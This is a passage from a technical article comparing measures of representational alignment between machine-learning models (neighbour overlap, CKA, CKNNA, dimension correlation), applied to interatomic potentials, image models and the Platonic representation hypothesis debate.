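| b | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| c | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| d | 7 | 49 | 1 |

Neighbour overlap with k = 1 is the fraction of inputs that have the same nearest neighbour in both models. In model A, the nearest neighbours of a, b, c and d are b, a, b and c, respectively. Model B has the same nearest neighbours, so its overlap with A is 1. In model C they are d, c, d and a, so its overlap with A is 0.

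Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance to compare layers, but it can also compare models. It is based on finding each input's nearest neighbour in one model, ranking that neighbour by its distance from the input in the other model, and averaging the ranks over all inputs. The result can change when the models are swapped. For example, if one model represents the disc's position and brightness and a second represents only its position, neighbours in the first are also close in the second, but neighbours in the second may differ greatly in brightness and so be far apart in the first.

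Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairs of inputs. Subtract the average embedding from every vector, and let K_ij be the dot product of inputs i and j in one model and L_ij the dot product in the other. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2 \,\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKNNA, the main measure in the survey of scientific models, restricts these sums to neighbours. The numerator includes a pair (i, j) only if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both models. Each sum in the denominator covers one model and includes the pairs that are neighbours in that model. If the dot products between neighbours are all about equal within each model, CKNNA is the same as neighbour overlap.

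The squared distance correlation between two models is the CKA formula applied to their centered distance tables. Each model's table contains the distances between all pairs of inputs. Centering subtracts the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adds the mean of the whole table.

The last column below gives the average result when model A's own coordinates are assigned to the four inputs at random.

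| Measure | A and B | A and C | Random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Average rank of A's nearest neighbour | 1 | 2.75 | 2 |
| CKNNA (k = 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.18 |
| CKA | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Squared distance correlation | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

Models A and B have the same neighbours but different distances, so the measures that use more than neighbour ranks are below 1. The maximum-likelihood TwoNN estimates are 1.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 1.5 for C. Four points are far too few for a serious estimate, but the example shows that models can share every neighbour and have different estimates, as A and B do, or share none and have the same estimate, as A and C do. Alignment scores also need a baseline, since a squared distance correlation of 0.58 here means no relationship.

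### A correlation built from dimensions

Basile and colleagues proposed a way to use dimension itself to compare models input by input. For each input, they join the two models' embeddings end to end into one longer vector. If d_A and d_B are the dimensions of the separate sets and d_AB is the dimension of the joined set, the dimension correlation is

$$\frac{d_A + d_B - d_{AB}}{\max(d_A, d_B)}.$$

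For the two models of the disc, d_A and d_B are both 2. The joined vectors record position, brightness and hue, so d_AB is 3 and the correlation is 1/2. If both models recorded position and brightness, d_AB would be 2 and the correlation would be 1. Shuffling one model's embeddings makes the two sets independent, which raises d_AB to 4 and lowers the correlation to 0.

Dimension correlation can find relationships that other measures miss. Basile and colleagues generated 5,000 points with four random variables and used sines and cosines to compute four new variables from them. The distance correlation between the two sets was only 0.01, so its square would also be of little use. The dimension correlation was 0.67. It should have been 1, but TwoNN estimated the joined set at 4.88 dimensions instead of 4.

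Errors can also create a correlation where none exists. TwoNN underestimates high dimensions more than low ones, so it might give 12 for each of two unrelated sets but only 20, instead of 24, for the joined set. The correlation would then be 4/12, or 0.33. Basile and colleagues found values as high as 0.39 after completely shuffling the embeddings of ImageNet photographs. They therefore compare the joined dimension with those from many random pairings, and by this test none of the shuffled results was significant.

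Without shuffling, the average dimension correlation between nine image models was 0.87, compared with a distance correlation of 0.50. When each model's embeddings were shuffled within classes and compared with the same model's original embeddings, the average dimension correlation was 0.62. This suggests that much of the information in a single model's embedding of a photograph depends on the photograph's class.

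However, a high dimension correlation does not require learning. Basile and colleagues passed MNIST digits through an untrained 15-layer network with random weights, and the correlation between its output and the raw pixels stayed above 0.75 because the network preserved much of its input. The measure detects only whether two models keep the same variables, and models that do may still arrange the inputs very differently.

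### Alignment among scientific models

Edamadaka and colleagues measured alignment between the models in their survey using CKNNA with k = 25. On QM9, models that read molecules as strings aligned with models that read atomic positions, especially Orb. This alignment was weaker than between models with the same kind of input, but stronger than the best that Huh and colleagues had found between language and vision models. One reason for the alignment is that QM9 molecules are close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the bonds written in a string nearly determine the atoms' positions. For proteins, sequence models and structure models aligned almost twice as strongly as the best such pairs for molecules.

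They also found that interatomic potentials with more accurate energies on OMat24 aligned more closely with UMA Medium, the most accurate model. Alignment is more direct evidence of convergence than a narrow range of dimensions, because it depends on how the models arrange particular structures. But training data could explain part of the trend. UMA was trained on OMat24, and other models trained on it should be both more accurate on it and more similar to UMA. The trend within the EquiformerV2 family is better evidence, because larger versions with the same training data were both more accurate and more closely aligned with UMA Medium.

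Models could also align partly because their embeddings all encode which elements a structure contains. Edamadaka and colleagues removed the part of each energy that a linear function of composition could predict, because different potentials learned from calculations with different energy conventions. They did not remove composition from the embeddings.

MACE-OFF, which trained on organic molecules, predicted QM9 energies well but aligned weakly with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues take this to mean that MACE-OFF learned a representation that works for small molecules but not more widely, and they note that Orb V3 does much better on a broader chemical benchmark. Another possible explanation is that the other models resemble one another because nearly all of them trained on inorganic materials.

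Whether the models grouped by training data or by architecture depended on how familiar the inputs were. On OMat24, models with the same training data aligned more closely than models with the same architecture. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were closer to EquiformerV2 models trained on the same data than to an eSEN model trained on other materials. On OMol25, which was unfamiliar to most of the models, they grouped by architecture instead.

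Information imbalance was also low for most pairs of models on OMol25, so they contained nearly the same information even though their energy predictions were poor. On OMat24, the weaker models differed much more in the information they contained. Strong agreement can therefore mean that models miss the same information. The estimated dimension was about 10 on both datasets, so it did not reflect this difference in agreement.

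Edamadaka and colleagues were more cautious in an earlier workshop version with 49 models. They called the alignment between different kinds of input "modest" for molecules and materials, though strong for proteins, and saw only "some hint" of convergence on a single best representation.

### Orb and MACE

The survey found that the conservative versions of Orb V3 align strongly with MACE, while the direct versions align weakly. *Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (Li and Walsh, 2025) found almost no neighbour overlap between either kind of Orb V3 and the equivariant models, which included four versions of MACE. The two studies differ in almost every detail of the comparison.

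| | Edamadaka and colleagues | Li and Walsh |
|---|---|---|
| Each point | A structure, averaged over its atoms | A single atom |
| Inputs | 50,000 QM9 molecules | 282,847 atoms in 27,136 crystals |
| Vectors | Last hidden layer | Similarities to chosen reference atoms |
| Measure | CKNNA | Neighbour overlap |

Li and Walsh replaced each atom's embedding with its cosine similarities to a set of reference atoms, usually 100, which they call anchors. This gives every model the same number of coordinates, so vectors from different models can be compared directly. But neighbour overlap doesn't require common coordinates, because the neighbours are found within each model separately. Li and Walsh report that the overlap was considerably higher in the original embeddings, so the anchors account for at least some of the disagreement with the survey.

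Averaging over atoms is another likely cause. In a crystal, atoms in equivalent positions can have surroundings that differ only by a rotation. An invariant model gives these atoms identical embeddings, but an orientation-sensitive model may not. Averaging over the whole structure can hide such differences and leave mainly those between compounds. Li and Walsh attribute the low overlap to Orb's lack of built-in symmetry, which fits this explanation. Computing both measures without anchors, on single atoms and on averages from the same crystals, would test this explanation.

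Li and Walsh found much more agreement at a coarse scale. Elements of the same chemical group clustered together in all seven models, but not in a MACE network with random weights. For one complex oxide, they averaged the atoms' vectors and compared each model with the largest MACE model. The cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.87 for every model except conservative Orb, which scored 0.54. Direct Orb scored 0.79, which reverses the order of the two Orb versions in the survey, but this is only one material.

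The models encoded a material's composition in largely similar ways, but they were less alike in how they encoded the difference between two crystal forms of the same compound. Titanium dioxide has several crystal forms, and Li and Walsh subtracted the vector for one from the vector for another. The cosine similarity between this difference in the largest MACE model and in the other models was only 0.14 to 0.47. Imperial College London's announcement, *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, describes the result for composition better than the result for crystal forms.

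Chorna and colleagues measured how well one potential's embeddings could predict another's. They compared MACE, PET-MAD, DPA-3.1 and UMA on individual atoms from a varied collection of structures, after scaling each model's embeddings to a total variance of 1. With one linear map for all atoms, the average error between different models was 0.66. The square of this error is the share of variance the map misses, about 44%. Among four versions of MACE with different training data, the average error was 0.31, or about 10% of the variance.

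They then fitted a separate linear map around each test atom, using its nearest neighbours in the source model. The average error between different models fell to 0.37, or about 14% of the variance. So the models contain much of the same information, but no single linear map can convert one model's arrangement of it into another's. Part of the improvement may be easy to achieve, because if an atom's neighbours in one model are also fairly close to it in the other, their average there is a good guess of its position.

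The errors also depended on which model's embeddings were used to predict which. The other models' embeddings predicted MACE's best and DPA-3.1's worst. PET-MAD's embeddings were slightly better than the others at predicting the remaining models', although PET-MAD had by far the smallest training set. One model's embeddings can therefore contain most of the information in another's without the reverse being true, and two similar dimension estimates would not reveal this.

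### Alignment among image models

The four families of image models that Yu and colleagues compared had similar average dimensions, but models from different families aligned much less closely than models from the same family.

Dimension was still related to alignment. When Yu and colleagues divided the ConvNeXt models into four groups by dimension, models in the lower-dimensional groups aligned more closely with one another. Dimension falls with size, so those groups probably contain more of the large models, which may align for other reasons. Comparing pairs of models with the same size and training data but different dimensions would show whether dimension itself is related to alignment.

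A single alignment score can also hide which parts of an embedding two models share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) tried to identify those parts in 162 models, including convolutional networks and transformers. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through each model, computed the similarity between every pair, and divided each model's table of similarities into 50 components. Each component has a weight of zero or more for every photograph.

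These components are often called dimensions, but they have little to do with intrinsic dimension, since the researchers chose to give every model 50. Mahner and colleagues tested whether a component of one model, such as one with high weights for food, has a counterpart in the others. They matched the components of each pair of models one to one, measured how similar the matched components' weights were, and adjusted the scores so that 0 meant chance agreement.

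The average scores of individual components ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of this analysis on a single model agreed only to about 0.84, which is the practical maximum, so the most widely shared components reached 64% of it. In 80% of models, at least one component scored in the top quarter and at least one in the bottom quarter, so most models have both widely shared structure and structure of their own.

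Human raters looked at the photographs with the highest weights for each component and found no common theme in 78% of the least shared components and in 4% of the most shared. The most shared components usually represented a kind of object, such as animals, sometimes combined with a similar appearance. But the less shared components were just as important for reproducing a model's table of similarities, so they are not merely noise.

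Architecture, training goal, training data, size and accuracy did not explain which models had more of the shared components. Untrained networks and raw pixels had scores close to zero, so the photographs alone do not explain the agreement here. Dimension estimates for image models rarely include such a control.

### The dispute over the Platonic hypothesis

Much of the dispute over the Platonic representation hypothesis is about how to measure shared structure. Huh and colleagues compared image and language models on 1,024 image-caption pairs, and usually reported the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other.

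*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* argues that the width and depth of models both distort similarity scores between them. For two unrelated sets of n vectors that vary equally in d directions, the average CKA is about d/n rather than zero, so wider models can seem more aligned when they aren't. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of many scores tends to be high by luck. For M pairs, this inflation grows at most like the square root of log M. Going from 12 to 32 layers, when comparing with a 24-layer model, raises that bound by only about 8%, so width is probably the more serious problem.

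The relevant width is the effective number of directions, not the number of coordinates. If we shuffle the pairing of two sets of embeddings, the average CKA works out as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_A\,\mathrm{PR}_B}}{n-1},$$

where PR is the participation ratio. For the one-coordinate models above, both ratios are 1 and n is 4, which gives the 0.33 in the table. For 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.02 if both ratios are 20 and about 0.2 if both are 200. Two models can thus have a higher CKA merely because their linear dimensions are higher. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), whatever the dimension.

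To correct for chance, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeats the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, on many random pairings, and uses the results to set a threshold that counts as zero similarity. After this correction, CKA and similar global measures mostly stopped rising with model size. Neighbour overlap still rose, but agreement on the distances between neighbours did not. The paper therefore proposes an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near one another. Even if this is right, the models' estimated dimensions need not converge, because TwoNN and similar estimators depend on the ratios of distances between neighbours.

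*From Plato to Aristotle* disputes the correction for global measures. When a score is the maximum over layers, one layer with a high effective dimension can raise the chance level for the whole model. Suppose the best match between two models is a CKA of 0.30, from a pair of layers whose own threshold is 0.05, but another pair has a threshold of 0.25. Rescaling so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1 reduces the 0.30 to 0.26 with the threshold of 0.05, but to at most 0.07 with the threshold of 0.25.

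For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction reversed the trend of CKA with model size, from 0.68 to −0.85. *From Plato to Aristotle* predicted this drop from the features of individual models, without comparing language with vision. LLaMA-1 came in only four sizes, so neither figure is strong evidence of a trend. The corrected trend kept its original sign when the analysis used a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end. Whether models converge globally is therefore still open.

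Neighbour overlap has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how many samples there are to choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with only 1,024 pairs, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree because neither has a closer option. With more images available, an image model may match a photograph of a car with other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with captions about the same make of car.

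Koepke and colleagues tested this with the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. With k = 10, the overlap was 0.135 for 1,024 pairs but only 0.008 when they searched for neighbours among 15 million, which is still far above the chance level of less than one in a million. When k was kept at 1% of the collection, the overlap changed little as the collection grew. They conclude that image and language models agree on broad categories but not on finer structure.

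*From Plato to Aristotle* replies that a larger collection with the same k compares the models over shorter distances, so the fall in overlap is at least partly an effect of scale. That is correct, but the models still disagree at short distances. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models with the same kind of input kept their overlap as the collection grew, so comparing over shorter distances does not lower the overlap for every pair.

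*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) looks for shared structure at larger scales by comparing minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. Larger image models generally aligned better with language models by this measure, but the trend weakened when the shared links also had to match closely in length. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that every such tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by the image and language models, so most of the agreement that appears global is local.

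The results of Koepke and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of dimension, because the distance to the nearest neighbour among n points in d dimensions shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d). When the collection grew from 1,024 to about a million pairs, the average cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour rose from 0.799 to 0.906 in DINOv2 and from 0.502 to 0.757 in OpenLlama. The distances therefore shrank by factors of about 1.46 and 1.43, which imply about 18 and 19 dimensions. The same calculation with ten neighbours gives about 15 and 20. The two models thus seem to have fairly similar dimensions, yet in a collection of 15 million pairs they shared, on average, fewer than 1% of their ten nearest neighbours.
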